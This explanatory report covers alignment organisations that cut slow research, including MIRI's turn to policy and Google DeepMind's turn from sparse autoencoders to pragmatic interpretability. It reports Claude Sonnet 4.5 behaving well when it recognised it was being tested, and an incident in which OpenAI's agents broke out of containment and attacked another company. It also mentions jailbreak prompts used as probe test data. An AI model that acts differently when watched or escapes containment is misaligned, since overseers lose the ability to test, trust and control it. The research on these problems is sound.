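# Cutting slow-maturing alignment research in favour of near-term work

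## What slow alignment research is, and who has cut it

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of it yields usable tools within months, while other lines may take ten years or more before anyone can apply them to a real system. Since 2022, several organisations have stopped, frozen or redirected this slower work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, moved its main effort to policy advocacy. Google DeepMind's interpretability team and the start-up Conjecture moved to research that gives quick answers on existing models. Some researchers in the field think the slow work should continue. The disagreement is partly about whether that work can succeed at all and partly about whether there is time for it.

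The payoff time of a line of research is the number of years from starting it to having something usable on a real AI system. Slow research has an expected payoff time of about ten or more years of human effort. Near-term work is research or advocacy that its backers expect to be usable within about two years. Plenty of work falls in between, and the forecasts usually come from people with a stake in the work.

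One example of near-term work is an audit that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts how Anthropic's researchers then compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to get a "steering vector", a direction in that activity corresponding to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the measured rate rose to roughly 8%. The fix was partial, and it is hard to be sure in such cases that the subtraction changes only the model's awareness of testing. But Anthropic could use it immediately on a model it was about to release.

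At the other end, researchers working on "tiling agents" study how an AI system that can modify itself might keep its goals through every modification. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, estimates that between one and ten people work on the problem. They produce theory, which can't help an engineer until someone finishes it, shows that real systems meet its assumptions, and designs a system around it.

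Payoff time is different from how soon a researcher finds out whether an idea worked. Google DeepMind's team gives its exploratory projects about two weeks before it looks for a test of the results, but asks only that its work pay off within about ten years. So a project can have fast feedback and a fairly long payoff time, and "near-term" in the sense above is a stricter standard than the team's own.

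A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that could change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many writers refer instead to AGI, artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median expected time to AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. Research that started in 2023 and took ten years would finish a year after the median date, but about four decades before the date that researcher expected.

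### Two slow lines of research

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what it is to be a goal-directed agent, without reference to a particular AI architecture. There is no agreed mathematical definition of what it means for a system to "want" something, and without one nobody can prove that a system wants the right thing. Researchers in the area try to supply such definitions for goals, decisions, concepts and the strength with which a system pursues an outcome. In the plan Arb Research describes, they would first work out rigorously what agents are and what it means for one to be aligned. They would then derive impossibility results and necessary conditions, and eventually design systems that stay safe even when they reason about and change themselves.

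This research appeals to people because its results would still hold for AI systems quite unlike today's. It is slow because it produces nothing an engineer could use until near the end, and researchers can check little of the early work against current models. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2021, it thought that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what the problem was likely to require.

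Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the network's outputs are good. Its rules aren't written by hand, so people can't look them up. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes the traditional procedure in its *18-month update* (2024) as splitting the network into components, then working out what each one does. The main method for splitting networks has been sparse dictionary learning, usually using a "sparse autoencoder". This rewrites the network's activity at a given moment as a combination of a few features from a long list, where each feature ideally stands for one recognisable concept.

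Both steps have turned out to be hard. Apollo Research points out that finding a feature does not tell a researcher how the network's parameters compute it. Its own replacement method, which splits up the parameters directly, was still limited to toy models after six months of development. Google DeepMind also describes "self-repair", in which other parts of a network compensate when an experimenter disables one part, so the experimenter cannot clearly tell what the disabled part did.

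Ambitious interpretability aims at a complete or near-complete understanding of a network, and it is slow mainly because that job is so large. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written in a personal capacity by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes a 2022 study of one simple behaviour in a language model. The circuit behind it included more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one word to another, and the explanation left out the model's other main type of component. The writer reports that the team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It does this in models that it trains from scratch to be easy to read, which differs from reading a model that a company has already built. Though optimistic, the writer names a fully interpretable GPT-1, a language model from 2018,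 as something the field could reach if it designs good measures and improves on them. A sympathetic reader suggested in a comment that "promising" in this area should mean that a line of work could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a good deal of AI labour on top.

Google DeepMind calls its alternative pragmatic interpretability, which means using any method, whether or not it examines a model's internals, on safety problems where researchers can measure progress now. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for goals concerning future models. In the Sonnet case, the goal was to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy was to suppress that behaviour in Sonnet 4.5.

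These fields differ greatly in size. Arb Research estimated in late 2025 that 100 to 200 people worked full-time on reverse-engineering networks and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. It estimated one to ten people each for most of the theoretical agendas closest to agent foundations. Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Still, one organisation's decision about one team can change an agenda with fewer than ten people, but it usually can't change a field as large as reverse-engineering.

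### Three decisions under one name

People who talk about "cutting long-term research" often run together three decisions that leave very different things behind.

An organisation can stop the research and put its effort into policy advocacy, as MIRI did in 2024. In January it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because its leaders had come to doubt that alignment research would succeed in time. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated these priorities and added that MIRI was still supporting various technical programmes. The *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of that month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. After such a decision the organisation no longer has the people to do the research, though it may continue elsewhere.

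A team can also keep its people and change its method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this during 2025, after disappointing progress on full reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, presented the change in a talk dated 1 December 2025 (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team believes its skills carry over to the new problems, and it does not claim that ambitious work elsewhere should end.

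Conjecture made a similar change much earlier, and faster. The company started in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. By November it had concluded, in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its interpretability researchers had proposed a new basic unit for analysing networks, the polytope, but the company judged that the idea currently had negligible practical use. Months of conceptual work had produced one main output, a theoretical account of how models like GPT behave, which experienced alignment researchers did not find helpful. The company switched from long, deep projects to much shorter cycles and reported that its interpretability team had learned more in the latest two months than in the six before. This report deserves modest weight because the company was assessing its own change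 after only two months. Conjecture also began working on coordination between AI laboratories, a small step in the direction MIRI later took. In February 2023 it adopted a new main safety proposal, Cognitive Emulation, which aims to build systems whose limits people can predict rather than to build an aligned AGI directly.

The least visible decision is to freeze a programme, keeping it at the same size and making no effort to expand it. MIRI did this with the same Agent Foundations team in 2021 and 2022, and mentions it only in a footnote to its 2024 strategy update. Nobody loses their job in a freeze, so outsiders have little reason to notice it. But few new people learn the work, which matters a good deal if the programme later closes.

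### The main cases since 2022

| When | Organisation | What it cut | What replaced it | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | MIRI | Growth of the Agent Foundations team (a freeze) | A search for more promising plans; writing up its views on AI risk | No separate reason for the freeze; its leaders had lost hope in their main research push, begun in 2017 |
| November 2022 | Conjecture | Long, deep projects in interpretability and conceptual work; further rounds of Refine, its incubator for independent researchers | Short research cycles and a single agenda; from February 2023, Cognitive Emulation | No meaningful progress so far; short timelines; limited funding |
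| 2023, announced January 2024 | MIRI | The priority of research, which continued at a lower rank | Policy and public communication | Alignment research unlikely to succeed in time; governments and public more receptive than expected |
| June 2024 | MIRI | The Agent Foundations team | No direct successor; policy and communication stayed on top | Significant results unlikely "within the relevant timeframes" |
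| 2025, announced around 1 December | Google DeepMind | Complete reverse-engineering as the team's aim; much of its work on sparse autoencoders | Pragmatic interpretability with proxy tasks | Disappointing progress; newer models allow better tests |

The reasons in the last column are the organisations' own, and the people affected can describe the same event differently. MIRI wrote that it and the Agent Foundations team were "parting ways", after its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or letting it carry on as a separate group with its own restricted funding. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" his team. In August he had been unemployed for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The two accounts agree on what happened but differ on who chose it. Demski's wording seems more accurate on that point, since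 MIRI also wrote in its own newsletter that its leadership made the decision.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024 after both of the team's leaders left. Its programme was not slow in the sense used for the others, because the team had given itself four years to solve alignment, as MIRI noted at the time. OpenAI's losses went well beyond this team. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left.

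### What the disagreement turns on

Whether these decisions were right depends heavily on three questions, and people who share the same worries about AI answer them differently.

One is whether people could pass unfinished research to AI systems to complete, which is called a hand-off. If this works, a project that would take people ten years should no longer be judged by that timescale, and a half-built theory or a partly understood network could be very valuable when capable systems arrive. If it fails, or if people cannot tell whether the AI systems' work is any good, research still unfinished by then may be worth very little.

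Another question is how much weight long timelines deserve. Someone who thinks transformative AI will probably come within five years can still give some chance to it taking twenty or thirty, and slow research is most likely to succeed if it takes that long. How much effort long timelines justify depends on how probable they are and on how much difference an additional researcher would make in them compared with short ones.

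The last question is whether a closed programme can be rebuilt. If an organisation could assemble a capable agent foundations team again in a year or two, it would lose little by closing one, since it could reverse the decision when forecasts change. But rebuilding might take most of a decade, because only a few people know what has already failed and they have moved on. In that case, an organisation that closes a programme because it expects advanced AI soon would be without a capable team for years if that forecast turned out to be wrong.

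## The case for policy first: MIRI's move away from alignment research

MIRI changed its main purpose several times before putting policy first, and lost hope in two research programmes at different times along the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong once he examined the problem, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning, according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update.

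In 2013 MIRI narrowed its work to research. It stopped hosting the Singularity Summit, a large public event, and cut back its outreach, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology from outside the organisation. Its main focus became agent foundations, along with helping the young alignment field outside MIRI start well. Ten years later MIRI reversed this decision and gave up slow research for public advocacy.

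### The 2017 programme and the verdict on it

In 2017, which MIRI later called a "big transitional year", it took on new research that depended much more on programming. Developers train modern networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps to reduce errors. MIRI's researchers instead wanted a foundation for AI whose reasoning people could follow from the start. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and Yudkowsky focused mainly on this programme. In 2018 MIRI began keeping most of its results private by default, so outsiders can't check how far the work got.

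In December 2019 MIRI still thought it was making steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was flawed, but he still had some hope for the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to new experiments.

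The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) tied the cut to MIRI's newer research directions, which MIRI had first described publicly in 2018 and had pursued alongside other programmes. The cut was not a verdict on agent foundations. MIRI named two new mathematical frameworks, one for thinking about agents and one for reasoning under uncertainty, as its most interesting public work of the year. The agent foundations team stayed at MIRI for another three and a half years.

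Soares also wrote that alignment researchers work under a deadline, so if a line of work moves too slowly, it is better to drop it for one that has a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. He used this argument in 2020 to choose between research programmes, and by 2023 MIRI's leaders had applied much the same reasoning to alignment research in general.

### From regrouping to policy

For the next two years MIRI had no main programme. Its senior people looked for better plans, argued with other researchers and wrote up their views. MIRI also supported agent foundations and the remains of the 2017 work on a smaller scale, and helped set up a shared office for other groups, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit that it admired. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI's spending fell from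 $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

Three developments in 2023 changed the minds of MIRI's leaders about where to focus. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they had expected, which made it seem more plausible that a dangerous AGI needed few further advances. Members of the public and policymakers also took the risk of extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's TIME article that March, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Prominent AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

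Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that autumn, attended a Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking each guest for their probability of doomsday. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) for the forum still described MIRI as a research non-profit that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. About five weeks later he announced MIRI's new priorities.

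In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out the more specific goal of convincing the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. It believed nothing less would prevent disaster.

The agent foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter gave a different reason from the 2020 verdict. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would give significant results in time. They did not write that the research had failed or that its theory was wrong, and MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and thanked it for a real attempt at one of the most crucial challenges facing humanity. The complaint was about speed, so it depends on a forecast of how much time is left. The team's place at MIRI also seems to have depended on the confidence of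 two people.

### The argument, premise by premise

MIRI's case for policy first has five parts.

1. **AGI could arrive soon.** MIRI's position in January 2024 was that the date is very uncertain, that AGI might be only a few years away, and that a wait of thirty years or more no longer looked likely. Its autumn 2023 poll (median 9 years, mean 14.6) fits this, and most of the researchers who answered expected AGI in under ten years.

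2. **Alignment research is too far behind.** In MIRI's view people know vastly less than they need to about aligning smarter-than-human systems, and most of the field works on questions that miss the central difficulties. At the end of 2024 MIRI put it more bluntly: the research, its own included, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

3. **Building such systems anyway would probably be fatal.** MIRI's *The Problem* states the view of its research scientists that smarter-than-human AI, if developers build it this decade, will cause an unprecedented catastrophe. With anything like present methods, they expect human extinction.

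4. **Governments might agree to stop.** This is the part that 2023 changed. MIRI had previously thought an enforceable international agreement so hard to get that it placed more hope in technical solutions, in spite of how little progress there had been.

5. **A halt would give research its time.** MIRI wanted governments to halt progress until humanity's understanding had "drastically changed". It also wrote that it had become more pessimistic that alignment research would have time to bear fruit if policy failed to buy the field more time.

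On MIRI's account, slow research can only work if somebody secures the time for it, so advocacy has to come first. The policy turn therefore isn't simply a rejection of slow research. Someone could accept this reasoning and still think that agent foundations is the right research to do in the end.

MIRI called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but chose them because every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to work. An opponent therefore has to show that research without an international halt has a better chance, or that MIRI in particular could contribute more through research, not just that a halt is improbable.

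The poll supports the first part less firmly than it may seem. A nine-year wait makes slow research hopeless only if the work needs much longer than that, so the argument relies heavily on MIRI's estimate of how far behind the field is. MIRI's researchers know the problem well, but their estimate is a judgement about a theory that doesn't yet exist, and nobody has a way to measure how far off that theory is.

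A commenter on the January 2024 update disputed the estimate, arguing that alignment might be solvable within ten years, perhaps much sooner, because only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Conceptual progress can seem absent until it comes suddenly. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before special relativity, and Lorentz and Poincaré came close to the theory without giving up traditional ideas of space and time. The commenter therefore wanted more people working from different starting points and worried about a general push towards policy.

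The comparison with physics is a little selective, since some scientific problems were never solved by a sudden insight. But it weakens the inference from "we have made little progress" to "there will be little progress". Someone on MIRI's side of the discussion replied sympathetically and identified the crux as the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. Without that premise, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

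Another commenter worried that if alignment seemed to advance in the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, people who had heard from MIRI that alignment was hard would stop listening to it on everything else. The same reply accepted that risk on the grounds that MIRI's claim was true, that saying so was honest, and that its position depended on the claim.

### Disagreement inside MIRI

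Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation. But she thought research was its greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term, and that it should keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers.

She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to regulate by measurement, and was not defending slow research as MIRI had practised it. She hoped the agent foundations experience would inform theoretical frameworks for this work. She thought that government scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies would respond better to strong technical arguments than to philosophical ones aimed at the public. She also expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus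 than from big regulatory successes within one to three years.

MIRI later did much of what she described. Its Technical Governance Team studies how governments could monitor and halt AI development, and it comments on draft standards and legislation. They still disagreed about how to divide the effort and whom to address, and MIRI put its public campaign first.

Soares and Yudkowsky differed from their colleagues in another way. Both believed that people at current levels of cognitive ability should not attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading minds to computers, and leave the problem to the resulting smarter people. If they are right, giving today's researchers more time would not be enough, and agent foundations would have been a poor bet even with a fairly long halt.

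### Who would do the research during a halt?

As soon as MIRI announced the team's departure, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would not want to sponsor research on the problems the pause is for. The commenter argued that the benefit of a pause is that people use the extra time, and that even if smarter people eventually took over, they would want as much earlier work as possible. Another commenter suggested maximising the product of the length of the delay and the rate at which researchers gain insights. By that measure, a year's delay in which nobody makes progress is worth nothing.

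Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more directions in future. He said its leaders lacked enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though he thought it good on balance that the work existed. He described MIRI as open to alignment research that would be valuable without a pause or only with one. Another participant asked him what research would fit either description, which was the right question because an organisation can be open to a kind of work without doing any of it.

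How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to MIRI's update, made this argument about mind uploading, and it also applies to agent foundations. An indefinite pause would leave time to build a research field from nothing after it begins, but if the pause is short or fragile, which the commenter thought more likely, the researchers have to be ready beforehand.

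The overall chance that alignment succeeds is *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*, where *h* is the chance of a halt, *a* is the chance of success during a halt, and *b* is the chance of success without one. With invented values of 5% for *h*, 50% for *a* and 1% for *b*, the total is about 3.5%. If advocates raise the chance of a halt to 6%, the total rises to about 3.9%. Researchers working without a halt would have to raise their own chance of success by about half to match that. This illustrates MIRI's argument, which is a strong one. But if the move to advocacy also leaves so few alignment researchers that the chance of success during a halt falls from 50% to 40%, the total is about 3.3%, which is lower than at the start.

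Closing one small team would hardly cause a loss of ten percentage points, though the whole field doing what MIRI did might. So the argument justifies a move to policy by some organisations much better than a move by all of them. It works best for an organisation with unusual access to policymakers and little remaining hope in its own research, which MIRI could reasonably claim to be.

There is also a practical case for separating research from advocacy. One commenter had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, arguing that agent foundations research should be ready in case AI systems became able to speed it up. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that the research would be healthier in an institution that believed in it, where it could raise its own money and set its own agenda. Another pointed out that MIRI could now be more controversial, and funders who disliked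 its politics could still support the research. These arguments favour the split only if such an institution is created.

### What the advocacy has achieved by late 2026

MIRI spent most of 2024 hiring and training people for its new teams, so its results begin in 2025. That September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a New York Times bestseller. In December, MIRI (2025) reported that it was spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington and that Bourgon had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons.

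By June 2026 the book had appeared in seven other languages. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists an article in The Hill calling for the US government to lead a global halt, and a daily news service about AI. It also describes a public debate that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson closed by supporting a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These examples mostly show that people heard the argument. It is much harder to say how many changed what they did because of it.

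The political change came in September 2026. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described such efforts in Britain and the United States. A week later, politicians from both American parties were on the programme of a Washington event organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Senator Bernie Sanders called there for a treaty with China (*'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, Common Dreams, 2026).

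On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department for AI. It would also pause advanced AI development. The bill came quickly, given that Sanders had told a livestream audience in April that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat.

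Neither bill is close to bringing about a halt, though. Republicans control Congress and are broadly hostile to regulation, and Casar and Sanders presented their bill as a priority for Democrats if they win the November midterms. The day before, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported both positions. The kind of halt MIRI wants requires agreement between the United States and China, and Trump opposes a halt.

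It is also hard to tell how much of the change MIRI caused. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and attacked another company. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. In a post from this autumn, MIRI itself credits Coxon's resignation, these calls and the series of incidents with starting a global conversation.

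MIRI argued in its 2024 update that even if policymakers weren't yet receptive, advocates could lay groundwork that would become useful after a serious but survivable AI disaster. A critic on LessWrong had already objected that MIRI would get the halt it wanted only after such a warning, and that it was unclear whether advocacy would make a difference in that case. The events of 2026 fit both accounts. Lawmakers acted after the incidents, and by then they had several years of prepared arguments available. MIRI's work seems likely to have affected what they proposed more than whether they acted, but nobody has good evidence on this.

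Some of the halts now under discussion would be temporary. At the Washington event, Sanders asked for a pause until a federal regulator was operating with clear rules, which might take only a few years. In June, Anthropic supported having the option of a temporary pause so that alignment research could catch up. Either pause would help most if there were already experienced researchers to use the time. MIRI did not originally ask for a permanent ban. In its 2024 update, MIRI said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, but acknowledged that regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to proceed.

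### What research MIRI still does, and whether others followed

Most of MIRI's research now serves its policy work. In June 2026 its Technical Governance Team announced six papers for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. The team has also compared four ways governments might handle advanced AI and concluded that only a global halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. It then wrote a sample treaty to show that a halt is possible. MIRI continued to support some alignment research after the agent foundations team left, but by the end of 2025 it supported only a small amount in-house. Its June 2026 newsletter includes no new alignment results.

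MIRI shifted its spending from research to advocacy while keeping broadly the same budget. It expected to spend $6.5 to $7 million in 2025, which is within the range of its research years. At the end of 2024 it had about two years of reserves and did not know how many of its former funders would support the new strategy. A year later its reserves had fallen to fifteen months.

MIRI is the clearest case of an alignment organisation that moved its main effort to advocacy after 2022, and it may be the only one. Conjecture took up coordination between AI laboratories in 2022, but alongside a new research agenda. ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti runs, is part of the same political campaign. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties, and he argues that merely slowing down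 would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He does not present this advocacy as a replacement for an earlier research programme.

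## The case for fast feedback: Google DeepMind's change of course on interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, also gave up a slow research goal, but for a different reason from MIRI's. MIRI's leaders thought there was too little time left. Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 improving a technique without finding out whether it was useful, and came to think this was a bad way to work however much time was left.

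The team set out its new approach, pragmatic interpretability, in December 2025. Most of the experience behind it came from work on sparse autoencoders, so the case for the change depends a good deal on what went wrong with that work.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each step, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called its activations. These are hard to read because single numbers tend to respond to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes superposition, the hypothesis behind most of this work. On this hypothesis, a model has more concepts to store than numbers to store them in, so it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers, and the directions overlap.

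A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it in two steps. An encoder turns the activations **x** into a much longer list **f** and sets every entry below a threshold to zero, so that only a few entries are active at once. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations. It has one direction for each entry in **f**, and it scales each direction by its entry and adds them all up to get an estimate, **x̂**. Training adjusts both steps to make this quantity small:

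‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* × (number of active entries in **f**)

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, the distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The term after it is a penalty for using many entries, and *λ* sets how strong the penalty is.

If a few entries are enough to rebuild the activations, each entry might correspond to a concept the model uses, and a researcher could identify that concept by looking at the texts that activate the entry. Training doesn't guarantee this, so Lieberum and colleagues call the entries "latents" and keep "features" for the concepts they hope to find.

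Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders, with over 30 million latents in total, for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The training took more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model.

### Why a lower error told the team little

In April 2024 the Google DeepMind team mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. It judged an autoencoder by how many latents were active on average and by how much worse the model predicted text when researchers replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. A new design counted as progress if it improved one measure without worsening the other, and the team found several that did.

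Nobody knew how to interpret these numbers. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but the team thought it highly unrealistic, and they couldn't tell what a smaller error would let a person do with the autoencoder. The error also didn't look like harmless noise, because when researchers made autoencoders larger, the new latents picked up concepts that had previously been part of the error. Lieberum and colleagues had themselves written that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of quality. Nanda later said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

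Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether the improvements carried over to a practical task. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they concluded that reconstruction error may be a poor stand-in for performance on the tasks people care about.

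### The probing tests

The practical task was probing. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about the text, such as whether the user is asking for help with something harmful. The standard version, a linear probe, uses all the activations. Researchers can also build a probe from a few latents of a sparse autoencoder. Nanda's team predicted that this sparse version would work better on unfamiliar data, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental quirks of its training examples.

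Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the prediction on harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples and evaluated them on 3,850 from other sources. The second set included jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

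The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training examples properly. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted them and did nearly perfectly on similar data, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the original ones. Its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with the autoencoders that had seen chat data. One cause seems to be that the autoencoders discarded information about harmful intent that was present in the model.

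The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in an early version of the test, though. By looking at the latents, they saw that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could succeed by spotting question marks. They fixed the data before making the comparison, and the linear probes benefited from the fix. The flaw might otherwise have gone unnoticed, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could catch similar problems.

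Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test, on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which sparse probes had the best chance of helping, such as very little training data or many wrong labels. They asked whether a researcher who already had five standard methods, and picked whichever did best on validation data, would gain anything by adding sparse probes. On average there was no gain. Sparse probes beat the alternatives on 2.2% of the datasets.

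They also looked into why researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for sparse probes. The Anthropic version used evidence from every word of a text, while the first comparison had used only the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues used every word on 60 of the datasets, the sparse probes won 19.6% of the time. That figure dropped to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way to use the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison.

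In one of their examples, a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected such mentions in English texts almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all. A researcher who trusted the label would have believed that the latent represented the concept of living rooms, when it mostly tracked some English words.

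The two probing studies are not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But Kantamneni and colleagues published theirs in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, and Apollo Research, a separate organisation, also found that linear probes beat sparse ones at detecting deceptive behaviour. Sparse probes do seem to be better at detecting personal information, though linear probes beat them when all the data is in English.

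### The unlearning test

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model after training, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Sparse autoencoders looked promising for this because a researcher could find the latents for the dangerous topic and switch them off.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this technique on two small Gemma models with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. A model guessing at random would get about a quarter of these right, so they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four answers. This left 172 questions for one of the models.

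They began with one latent that responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero made no noticeable difference. When they set it to about −20 wherever it was active, the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, with more than 99% probability. Its answers on unrelated subjects did not get worse. With 10 to 20 latents, they could suppress correct answers to a significant share of the biology questions.

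But an existing method, which retrains some of the model's parameters, removed about as much knowledge and did less damage to the model's answers on subjects such as history and geography. The autoencoder method did better at preserving the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to change a lot before the method could compete. They also pointed out that the autoencoder method didn't change the parameters, so the knowledge was still in the model.

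This is weaker evidence than the probing results because it comes from a first attempt on small models. Others have since disputed it, including in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025).

### The decision to put autoencoders aside

By April 2025 the team had decided to stop prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders for the moment. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results were "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They changed course because several other projects on probing, unlearning and steering had also disappointed, and the clear successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find important tasks where they beat simple methods.

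Nanda later said that autoencoders work well when a researcher doesn't know what is going on inside a model and wants ideas, but that simple methods do better when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. In one project the team supervised, researchers studying why models make things up found latents they had not been looking for, which responded to people and things the model knew facts about. When the researchers increased or decreased these latents, the model invented answers it would otherwise have declined to give, or declined to answer simple questions.

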